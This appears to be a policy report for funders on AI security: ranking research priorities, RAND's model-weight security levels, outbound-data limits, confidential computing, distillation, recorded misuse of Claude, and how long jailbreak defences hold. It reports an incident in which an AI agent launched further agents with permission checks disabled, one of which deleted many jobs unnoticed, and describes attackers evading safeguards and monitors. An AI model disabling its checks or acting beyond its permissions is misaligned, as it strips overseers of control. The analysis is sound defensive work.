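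Several approaches to easing the race depend on verification, but it does badly in two of the three rankings. Chaver shortlists it, and only 20 to 30 people work in the field. In the IAPS survey, monitoring and verification built into hardware ranks 49th and is among the areas experts disagreed about most. Gekker and colleagues devote none of their 18 priority areas to verifying limits on AI development, although they mention that a secure module for weights could help with verification.

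The scores will also go out of date quickly. One project in the agenda would use formal verification, or mathematical proof that software can't do certain things, to stop AI agents from breaking security rules. It scores 35.20 on importance and 0.03 on cost-effectiveness. Gekker and colleagues say this work used to be extremely labour-intensive but that AI coding agents may make it practical at scale. If the effort fell by nine-tenths and the importance score stayed the same, the cost-effectiveness score would rise tenfold, to about 0.3. Funders should therefore ask for a new estimate of effort before they reject a project based on an old one.

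### Who would profit from the recommendations

Three of the agenda's authors, including its lead author, work for Irregular, and two of them are co-founders who own shares. Irregular sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI companies and governments. The paper's disclosure statement lists four recommendations that could expand this market: red-teaming specifications, auditing protocols, security standards, and partnerships between governments and companies to invest in security. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and the workshop. The agenda also recommends tools for monitoring AI agents, and another author co-founded Watertight AI, a startup that sells such tools.

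To manage these conflicts, RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations could affect, and received the full disclosure statement before they began. RAND asked them to judge whether the interviews, workshop or scoring could favour the authors' companies, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

This is more than most policy papers do, and a commercial interest doesn't make a recommendation wrong. Auditors know a lot about what is wrong with audits. But the safeguards can't replace the missing data. Auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications have the second- and third-highest cost-effectiveness scores, and both depend on effort ratings and project counts that readers can't inspect. The project counts are a particular concern because somebody had to judge which existing work was aimed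 closely enough at each project to count. Many companies already sell red-teaming, for example, but few have tried to write specifications for attacks at the level of a leading state. Counting all the companies that sell red-teaming would have lowered the specifications' score considerably.

The paper also identifies its scorers only by sector and expertise, so readers can't tell whether any of them work for competitors or customers of the authors' companies. A funder who plans to spend heavily on audits could ask the researchers for the underlying scores, or have a few people with no stake in the market repeat the count.

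The other rankings have less commercial conflicts of interest. Many of the IAPS respondents would be applying for grants in the fields they rated. Chaver works for a funder that invites applications for work on the shortlist, so the funder has a reason to publicise these problems but no obvious reason to prefer them to others.

### A separate test for racing

None of the scores measures whether a project would make developers or states race less. The workshop experts rated how much each project would advance AI security. The IAPS respondents rated how much it would reduce severe harm, and may not have considered racing. Chaver didn't use the risks of concentrated power or a pre-emptive strike to order the shortlist.

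Gekker and colleagues discuss racing in their descriptions of individual projects. They warn that a government that publicly calls its AI assets strategic targets may advertise their value and vulnerability and invite the attacks it wants to deter. They hope that confidential computing will start a "race to the top", because companies could prove their security is strong instead of only claiming it. The experts may have considered some of this, but nobody asked them to score it.

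As a separate test, a funder can ask whether a project's success would give a developer or state that fears its rivals more reason to slow down, or less. The table below applies this test to five projects from the agenda, only as an illustration. The effects on racing are judgements based on the models and approaches in earlier sections, and nobody has measured them. Projects that could ease the race come first, then those with little or mixed effect, then those that could worsen it. Within each group, the order follows the published cost-effectiveness scores.

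| Project | Place on cost-effectiveness | Possible effect on racing | Place after the racing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared resource hub | 1 | Little | 3 |
| Protocols for auditing AI companies | 2 | Eases it if rivals can see and trust the results | 1 |
| National deterrence strategy | 3 | Could worsen it by making AI look like a military prize | 5 |
| Tamper-proof module for weights | 4 | Mixed: protects a leader's time for safety work, but makes a lead more valuable | 4 |
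| Confidential computing | 5 | Could ease it if it lets outsiders check what a data centre is doing | 2 |

The auditing protocols move to first place, but only if other companies can see the audits' main findings. Many audits, including those under the White House accord, don't meet this condition, so a funder that wants the project to affect racing has to pay for ones that do.

Confidential computing rises the most in the ranking, from last to second, but its new rank is also the least certain. Keeping weights encrypted would reassure a rival only if the hardware also produced trustworthy evidence about what it was running. A project to let an outside inspector check that evidence might pass the test, but a project to make confidential computing 5 percent faster would not.

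The funder's view of the leading developer can greatly affect the ranking, as with the module for weights. A funder who is confident that the developer would use its lead to take precautions would put the module in the first group, where it would rise to second place. A funder who expects the developer to keep going at full speed would leave the module where it is or rank it lower.

Adding these judgements to the formula as another multiplier would be a mistake. The cost-effectiveness scores of the five projects differ by a factor of more than 100, so a modest bonus for easing the race would barely change the ranking, and a bonus large enough to matter would make it depend on a guess. The test is more useful for choosing between projects of similar cost and for spotting those that need redesigning. For the deterrence strategy, for example, Gekker and colleagues suggest research on how rival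 states would interpret different American policies and how a conflict might escalate. A funder worried about racing could pay for that research first and decide whether to support the rest after seeing the results.

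## Stopping theft of models and research secrets

The scale from SL1 to SL5 comes from RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, and most later work on theft either refines the scale or is about how to reach its upper levels. An AI company can already buy most of what it needs to keep out criminals. Keeping out the best intelligence services would also require new buildings, better chips, stricter vetting, and solutions to several open research problems.

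### How RAND's scale works

The scale is based on the attacker. RAND (2024) lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Some are ordinary, such as tricking an employee into giving up a password. Others include bribing staff, tampering with equipment before delivery, and a military takeover. The researchers then assessed how likely each of five classes of attacker was to succeed with each method.

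An attacker trying to steal a model can look for an existing flaw in the software that trains and runs it. An amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting one, while the most capable state would have more than an 80 percent chance. These figures are judgements, because nobody has observed enough of these attacks to measure how often they succeed.

To reach a security level, a company has to stop the matching class of attacker on every route that class is likely to use. If an attacker has a 20 percent chance of succeeding on each of five independent routes, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 percent. Closing one route completely lowers this only to 59 percent.

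### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security assessments put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. It attributed the ratings to two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that neither is fully at SL3. The Free Press Journal (2026) quotes her as calling this "well below" what a company needs against a state like China.

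Anthropic's own account is similar. An appendix to its August 2026 risk report covers weight security, and ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security researcher's analysis, goes through it in detail. Anthropic designed its protections to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack through chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic writes that no frontier developer can currently stop those attackers. The lack of protection against sophisticated insiders could by itself explain a rating slightly below SL3, because RAND's SL3 is supposed to cover insiders as well as organised crime.

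Anthropic lists ten controls, including hardware security keys, a list of the only programs that may run, and approval by two people before anyone gets access to weights. The public version hides caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Hiding them is a sensible precaution against attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging how strong the controls are.

The same report describes an incident that Anthropic's automated monitoring missed. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of these deleted a large number of other jobs. The monitoring covered neither the employee nor the agents, so staff found out only because the jobs had disappeared. Anthropic has since added controls that would very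 likely have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still doesn't cover all use of sensitive clusters, which is the kind of gap a thief with an employee's credentials would look for.

A company's security also depends on its suppliers. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that model weights can be no safer than the cloud provider whose computers hold them. Anthropic had promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, which the critique takes to include teams at the companies that host its models. It concludes that Anthropic probably can't withstand those teams. The technical point is sound even if the critique misreads the promise. An assessment of an AI company that covers only its own staff and offices will overrate the company's security.

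### Getting to SL3

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out SL3 as a list of 262 controls. RAND adapted them from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) catalogue for federal systems, so many security teams already know the format. The controls address 31 attack routes that organised criminals or insiders could feasibly use. RAND expects that a company could add the controls step by step within six to 12 months.

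Preventing theft is mostly engineering that companies can buy or build with known methods. In 2024 RAND recommended keeping all copies of a model's weights on a few monitored systems, cutting the number of people with access, and hiring outsiders to attack the defences. It considered these steps feasible within a year, but few companies had taken them.

The work can still disrupt a company. In April 2026 Anthropic began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, partly because its Mythos model had become a likely target for well-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Teams reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and blocked unapproved outbound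 traffic from computing clusters. Most teams had met their targets by early summer.

A philanthropic funder has little reason to pay for such work at a company that can raise billions. A grant would be better spent on an independent check that the 262 controls are in place, including at the cloud provider, or on helping a smaller developer that has a dangerous model but no large security team.

### How a limit on outbound data slows a thief

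Model weights are very large files, so a defender can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the secure environment where they are stored. Anthropic does this with what it calls egress bandwidth controls, and it described its first version as preliminary. If the limit is low enough, a thief who gets past every other defence still needs a long time to get the weights out, which gives the company time to notice.

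The minimum time needed to steal a model's weights is their size divided by the permitted transfer rate. Suppose a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights) and stores each in two bytes. The weights then take up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At a limit of 10 megabits per second, copying them takes 1.6 million seconds, or 18.5 days.

A thief may be able to shrink the file first by storing each parameter in half a byte, which makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the transfer time by three-quarters.

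| Limit on outbound data | Time to copy 2 terabytes | Time after shrinking to 0.5 terabytes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 44 hours | 11 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 185 days | 46 days |
| 0.1 megabits per second | 5.1 years | 1.3 years |

The model size and limits are only examples, and the calculation depends on several assumptions:

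- Every route out of the secure environment passes through the limit. A 2-terabyte drive fits in a pocket, so the company also has to search people and lock down equipment.
- The thief needs all the weights. Part of a model is usually of little use.
- The thief can use the whole permitted flow. If honest traffic takes up most of it, the theft takes longer or somebody notices the disruption.
- There is only one way out. Two sites with the same limit would let a thief copy half the model from each and finish in half the time.

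The limit can't be arbitrarily low, because the company wants to use its model. Suppose staff and AI agents outside the secure environment receive a million tokens (word fragments) a second from it, at about four bytes each. That takes 32 megabits per second, which is enough to copy out the weights in 5.8 days. But much of what a model writes is reasoning that nobody outside needs to see. If nine-tenths of the tokens stay inside, 3.2 megabits per second is enough, and copying the weights takes 58 days. If monitoring would also catch a thief who used more than 5 percent of that bandwidth, stealing the weights undetected would take more than three years.

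How long a theft needs to be delayed depends on how fast models go out of date. At 1 megabit per second, a thief who doesn't shrink the file gets a model that is about six months old. 80,000 Hours estimated that China's best models trail America's by six and a half months, so a Chinese developer might gain little from the theft. It would gain more if the stolen model was one of the stronger ones that American companies haven't released.

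A limit on outbound data is therefore one of the better protections for its price, and a company can test whether it works. The remaining research is mainly about how to get useful work out of a model when it can send out only a little data.

### What SL5 would take

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that works with security staff from frontier AI companies, published a first draft of a standard for SL5 in March 2026. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attack by a leading state that commits a thousand specialists and $1 billion. It also assumes that the attackers' skills are years ahead of public knowledge and that they can use access their state has built up over decades.

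The draft protects the weights with one isolated network inside another. The outer network, which researchers use for experiments, can link several sites but has no connection to the internet. It contains "weight enclaves", the only places where computers can touch the weights directly. Each enclave must fit within a single facility and has a physical limit on outbound data. Nobody may write code interactively in an enclave. Programmers must write and test a program elsewhere and sign it cryptographically before the enclave will run it.

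The buildings would resemble those where governments handle secrets. They would have no windows unless safety codes require them, no wireless devices, and shielding that stops computers' radio emissions from leaking information. Staff would enter through double doors that admit one person at a time. Two people with the highest level of vetting would always have to be present and escort everyone else, including suppliers.

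Such a network has no outside connections, so a company couldn't use it to sell public access to a model. Thiergart and colleagues intend it for a company close to automating AI research, which they expect to earn more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. If they are wrong, few companies will want SL5 in this form, however good the technology becomes.

Developers increasingly want to train one model across several data centres, which have to exchange updates. Sending an update as large as the weights in the example from one enclave to another once a day would require about 185 megabits per second. A connection that fast could also carry the weights out in a day. The draft therefore requires staff to carry large amounts of data between enclaves on encrypted drives, and says this may make training across sites impractical.

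Some parts of SL5 are available now, while others depend on research that may fail. The table starts with the needs that companies can meet most easily.

| What SL5 needs | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Two-person approval, security keys, lists of permitted programs | Products that companies already use | Consistent use on every sensitive system |
| Shielded buildings with controlled entry | US government construction standards | Versions for AI data centres, and years of planning and building |
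| Vetting that catches foreign agents | Background checks and interviews | Probably government help or new legal powers |
| Chips that protect weights even from someone who can open them | Partial protection in commercial chips | Years of design work by chip makers |
| Secure links between distant sites | Certified encryption devices | Evidence that any such link can withstand a leading state |
| Screening of incoming data for hidden attacks | Detectors that skilled attackers can evade | A research breakthrough |

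The last row matters because an attacker may want to sabotage a model instead of stealing it, for example by poisoning its training data. Under the draft, all outside data stays in a separate area until software has screened it, and people review what the software flags. But Thiergart and colleagues write that even the best available detection is inadequate against sophisticated attackers.

The Task Force wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Gekker and colleagues expect it to take five years or more, which would mean 2031 or later. The unsolved problems in the Task Force's draft make the later date look more realistic. The draft is still right to begin with the slowest items, since money can't do much to speed up a building or a chip design at the last minute.

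### Keeping weights encrypted on the chip

In the version that SL5 requires, confidential computing works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each AI chip, which gives the chip an identity that nobody can forge.
2. When the chip starts up, it records which software it has loaded and signs the record with a protected key.
3. The owner of the weights checks the signed record from a distance. If the chip is genuine and is running approved software, the owner sends it the encrypted weights.
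4. The chip blocks the host computer (the ordinary machine it is attached to) from its memory, and only then decrypts the weights.
5. The chip encrypts its results before it lets the host read its memory again.

The third step, which engineers call remote attestation, could also help outside inspectors check limits on AI development.

Commercial chips don't yet do all of this. According to Thiergart and colleagues, the memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a secure area in the host's main processor, so a flaw in that processor could expose the weights. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. The chip has to decrypt the weights to use them, so a state that obtains a running machine may be able to read them while they are decrypted.

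A subtler weakness is that chips don't currently prevent approved programs from being combined in harmful ways. Suppose one approved program copies weights into a part of memory meant for results, and another sends whatever it finds there to the user. Running them in that order leaks the model, even though each program does its proper job.

Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible solutions. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, makes the chip check each task and the order of tasks, and doesn't rely on the main processor. The other is to combine many small operations into a few large ones and verify that these can't leak weights, alone or together. This works without the chip makers' cooperation but makes the software harder to write.

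Confidential computing scored badly for cost-effectiveness as a single project, but it could be split into smaller projects that address these gaps. Nvidia doesn't need a grant to make its existing protections faster, but a small team could test whether approved programs leak weights when used together, or build and attack a prototype based on a design like Ascend-CC. Such work could also persuade a manufacturer to change its next chip, though according to the draft, companies have to request changes early in the design process.

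### Secrets that fit in a conversation

Limiting outbound data does almost nothing to prevent the theft of algorithmic insights. A 20-page description of a new training method might take up 50 kilobytes. At a limit of 1 megabit per second, stealing a 2-terabyte model would take 185 days, but stealing that document would take 0.4 seconds.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identify 44 ways to obtain insights. The experts they consulted considered spying through people highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. A firewall can't stop employees from giving away ideas in conference talks or casual conversations, which they may do without meaning any harm.

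The main defence is compartmentalisation, or dividing up information so that few people know a whole method and few computers hold it. OpenAI calls its version "information tenting", and from mid-2024 it sharply reduced the number of employees who could learn about new algorithms. The Ukrainian news site Babel reports that team members working on OpenAI's o1 model, code-named Strawberry, had to check that a colleague was also in the "Strawberry tent" before discussing it in shared office space. Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, adds that the company put fingerprint readers around its offices and cut computers off from the internet unless someone approved the connection.

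The obvious drawback of tents is that they prevent conversations between projects. Researchers often make progress because someone on another project recognises a problem. Nobody seems to have measured how much tents slow research, and a funder could pay to find out. Without an estimate, a company has to decide whether to accept a visible delay to reduce the risk of a leak it may never discover.

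Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five security levels for insights to match the five for weights. The first two are basic good practice. The third adds formal rules for classifying data, a programme to detect insider threats, and separate network areas, which a company can probably manage without changing its character. The fourth and fifth limit travel and conversation, and might need government support. A company can choose different levels for the two assets, such as the fourth for weights and the second for insights. But protecting insights well also requires protecting weights, because someone who has the weights can work out some of the methods behind them.

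No security level prevents employees from changing jobs. Wilkins notes that in 2025 Meta reportedly offered some OpenAI researchers packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. A researcher who accepts such an offer still knows which experiments failed, even without taking any files. Even expensive protection may therefore only delay the spread of an idea to rivals in the same country. It probably does more against foreign rivals, who find it harder to hire the same people.

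The choice also affects construction costs. The SL5 draft requires fewer building measures to protect only weights and encryption keys than to protect research secrets as well. A funder that pays for designs should ask for the weights-only version first, because it is cheaper and disrupts research less.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation requires only a large number of the original model's answers, so it can be done without a break-in. The copy is usually worse than the original, but the copier saves much of the work of discovering how to get good answers. Records of a model's reasoning are especially useful because they show how it reached an answer.

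OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this before DeepSeek released a competing model in January 2025, and OpenAI then tightened its own security considerably. In September 2026 Anthropic named Moonshot and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers it accuses of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. In both cases the accuser competes with the accused and holds most of the evidence.

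According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August risk report counts a distillation attack as successful if the attacker collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and training on them makes a model measurably better at coding, cyberattacks or biology. An attacker with 100 accounts could collect 10,000 transcripts in a month by taking little more than three a day from each, which would look like ordinary use. The 151 million messages that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba were much easier to notice.

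Because careful attackers are hard to detect by volume, Anthropic also makes each transcript less useful to them. It shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the original. A smaller model also now shortens and rewords many of the notes the main model writes between steps of a task, such as between running a program and reading a file.

To test these defences, Anthropic trained basic models on real transcripts and compared the results. The defences clearly reduced how much coding and cyberattack skill these copies gained, but the results for biology were mixed. At the end of July 2026, the defences together covered only one model, Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic described them as "not yet highly robust" against someone trying to get around them.

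This kind of test is a good model for outside research because it measures how much a copier gains, not how many accounts a company has closed. An independent team could repeat it with several developers' models and measure how much the defences hinder honest customers, who may want to see a model's reasoning to find mistakes. A company can make copying less efficient but can't prevent it entirely, because copiers can learn from the same useful answers it sells to customers.

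Attackers can also get access through a company's suppliers. In April 2026, contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key for using its models. For about two weeks they had access to models including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released generally. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and found that nobody had reached any weights. But its limits on who could use the model had failed, and securing the weights did not prevent that.

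Anthropic expects that as it checks customers more strictly and makes it harder to copy its models through distillation, stealing the weights will become more attractive by comparison. A funder that pays for distillation defences should therefore check that the same company's weight security isn't much weaker.

### Costs, and the case for government help

For the leading companies, the time lost to better security may matter more than the money spent on it. In late 2026 Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, partly to protect its weights better. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work. It had set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and planned to move more research into similar environments. Amodei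 called the delay of at least six weeks substantial, because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

This delay shows that a company will sometimes accept a real setback for security even when the law doesn't require it. But acting alone has limits. A company can absorb a six-week delay, but SL5's restrictions would be permanent, and a rival that didn't accept them would gain a little every month.

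In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that companies will spend too little on security because of the competition just described and because most of the harm from theft or sabotage falls on other people. If a foreign state plants a hidden weakness in a model for use in a war, for example, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. Nevo led the RAND work that produced the security levels, so the essay isn't an independent endorsement of them, but neither reason depends on how the levels are defined.

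Opponents of regulation answer that companies already have strong incentives to protect models that cost billions. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, thinks this is too optimistic and wants the government to treat AI companies as strategic national assets. Arnold's strongest point is that secure data centres and supply chains take years to build while models improve within months, so a company that waits until a model is clearly dangerous will have nowhere safe to put it.

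Governments can also supply things that companies can't buy, such as classified information about who is attacking and how. They can vet people more thoroughly, and some have anti-tampering technology that they have never shared. Their hackers can test a company's defences with methods that no commercial tester has. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, argues that the companies could do much more themselves and "should frankly be required" to.

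Nevo proposes a programme of two to three years led by the White House, with work for different agencies:

| Area | Proposed work |
|---|---|
| Software | The defence research agency DARPA funds ways to rewrite insecure code and to prove mathematically that software is safe |
| Hardware | DARPA and the National Science Foundation fund tamper-resistant chips and confidential computing; the Commerce Department traces where components come from |
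| People | The cybersecurity agency CISA and the government's vetting service develop screening for AI staff |
| Buildings | The defence or energy department builds small pilot sites, then full data centres |
| Testing and intelligence | Intelligence agencies and the military's cyber command attack important AI systems every quarter and share warnings with companies |

The full data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with companies, as it does its national laboratories. Nevo argues that developing the tools wouldn't slow AI progress, because nobody would have to use them yet. That is true of the research, but a company that moved its models into such a data centre would work more slowly. Government ownership could also give officials a lot of control over the most capable models, and rivals abroad might take the secrecy as a reason to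 race.

The pilot sites avoid most of these problems. They would be large enough to run a frontier model but not to train one, so they would cost much less. Engineers could use them to find out which parts of the SL5 design fail before anyone commits tens of billions. The sites could also hold a model found to be dangerous only after training. A philanthropic funder couldn't build the full data centres, but it could pay for a pilot's design or for a study of which existing buildings could house one.

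## Preventing misuse of models run by their developers

Protecting a model's weights doesn't stop customers from misusing it, since they only need an account. Developers catch some of this misuse and publish reports on it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable cases, so they show what people have managed to do with its Claude models but not how common such misuse is.

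### Who misused Claude, and what they gained

The most skilled attackers were probably Russian spies. Anthropic links them to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the US government has tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service, according to CNA's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Defenders usually slow such a group by learning to recognise its malicious software, which forces it to write new tools. This group had AI agents rewrite its tools, so detection did little to slow it.

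Criminals mostly gained speed and scale. Suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They then collected login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. A lone French-speaking activist took about 140,000 records, including people's political opinions, from a campaign platform. Anthropic concludes that the sophistication of an attack is no longer strong evidence of who is behind it.

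In northern Yemen, a group used Claude in place of software engineers to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the group had built simulation tools that work without Claude.

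The five biology cases are harder to judge. They involve working scientists, and Anthropic doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. One researcher was planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. The safeguards on Anthropic's better models confined this person to its weakest ones, which helped mainly with clerical work and study design. In another case, a customer used the stronger Opus 5 to draft a whole grant application in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The research could help people weaken such viruses or preserve what makes them dangerous, and the safeguards didn't block the request.

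Anthropic itself estimated how much Claude added to attacks, and it had no comparison group. Spies and criminals broke into networks long before they had AI. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 percent of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse had used AI to write malware and similar tools. These account holders wanted such tools, but some could have written them without AI.

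Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Strong safeguards may be the reason, but Fable was generally available for only about two of the eight months, and Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices.

### A trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to two groups. The comparison group of 76 could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the best models that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

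Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks that together model how a scientist would build a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and the assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

The main test was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent), which was not a significant difference. On growing cells, the easiest of the three tasks, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube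 as more helpful than any AI model.

The trial is better evidence against a very large effect than against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues had expected 19 percent of the internet group to finish the core tasks, and far fewer did. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

It also doesn't settle the question for today's models. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some very complex biological tasks. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. But these judgements rest largely on tests outside the laboratory, and Hong and colleagues found that mid-2025 models did much better on such tests than when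 novices used the models.

The scientists in Anthropic's report may gain more from models than novices do, because they can usually tell when a model is wrong and novices often can't. On the other hand, the trial supplied a working laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The result is evidence against the models of 2025 having turned beginners into bioweapon makers, but it is little guide to what trained people could do with the models of late 2026.

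### How the layers of safeguards work

Developers combine several safeguards because each one sometimes fails. They start by training the model to refuse harmful requests. In a test reported in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. The comparison probably overstates Astra's improvement, because OpenAI builds such tests from prompts designed to defeat its earlier models, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

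Even a 91.5 percent refusal rate is weak protection against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts worked would be 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or 59 percent.

Developers therefore add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and high-risk work that both attackers and professional testers do, such as developing ways to exploit a flaw. They are meant to allow clearly harmless work, such as fixing a known flaw. The fourth group is low-risk requests, which occasionally help an attacker. Anthropic would like to allow these but blocks many as a safety margin. When a classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, a less capable Claude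 model answers instead, so honest users usually still get an answer, but a worse one.

Anthropic faced this trade-off in June 2026. Three days after Fable 5's launch, the US government put export controls on the model because Amazon researchers had found a way past some of its safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended Fable 5 for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the weakness was minor, since less capable models could find the same software flaws. The company still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

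Monitoring accounts can catch projects whose individual requests look innocent. In one of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager in Moscow asked for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches. Only the whole pattern suggested that the goods were for Russian government and defence customers. OpenAI also uses what it knows about an account to make its model Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from users it considers high-risk.

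Monitoring requires records, but some business customers have contracts under which the developer doesn't keep their conversations. Banned users may also return. An operator whose accounts Anthropic banned in May 2026 was back within days.

The last layer is tiered access, which gives verified users abilities that the developer blocks in the public version. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can use it directly. OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to verified users in 2026. It also planned to give defenders access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, after the first testers, through a programme called Daybreak Blue.

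Access tiers help because the right response to a request often depends on who is making it. A hospital's security team and a criminal may both ask for the same test of the same software. Anthropic now believes that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological abilities. But these programmes can shut out capable students and small laboratories without a well-known institution behind them, and they give attackers a reason to steal verified accounts. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

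### How long a safeguard holds

The share of harmful requests that a safeguard stops depends heavily on which requests the tester tries. The UK AI Security Institute therefore also measures how long its experts need to find a general way around a model's safeguards. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025) reported that this time rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours between models released six months apart. Experts needed about 5 hours to get help with biological misuse but only 10 minutes for some other harmful content. They eventually got around the safeguards of every system they tested.

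More capable models weren't much harder to defeat. In Davies's data, capability accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance, so the improvement seems to come mainly from developers' work on safeguards.

In 2026 the Institute's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the Institute's experts found a bypass for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. Anthropic's tests of Fable 5.1 in September found no failure of the most serious kind.

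Expert hours measure the effort needed to discover a weakness. Once someone shares the weakness, others may need only minutes to exploit it. The Institute has also published an automated attack that works against the best-defended systems, so a figure based on human effort can quickly become outdated.

To decide which failures are urgent, Anthropic has drafted a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how much a failure adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A failure that adds nothing to existing tools scores zero.

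That is sensible for setting priorities, but it makes one company's score depend on what its rivals release. If a competitor launches an equally capable model with almost no safeguards, a failure in Fable's safeguards becomes less serious on the scale, even though Fable hasn't changed. If developers used the scale to decide which safeguards to keep, every careful developer would have a reason to weaken its safeguards as soon as one careless developer released an equally capable model.

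### False alarms in a billion requests

A classifier with a false alarm rate of 0.1 percent wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. Suppose it screens a billion requests, of which 10,000 are harmful, and catches 99 percent of the harmful ones. It flags 9,900 harmful requests and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flag in a hundred is correct. At five minutes per flag, human review would take about 84,000 hours.

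The developer can instead send flagged requests to a slower, more accurate AI check. Suppose this second check keeps 95 percent of the correct flags and only 1 percent of the false alarms.

| Stage | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 9,900 | about 1,000,000 | 1% |
| Second check | 9,405 | about 10,000 | 48% |

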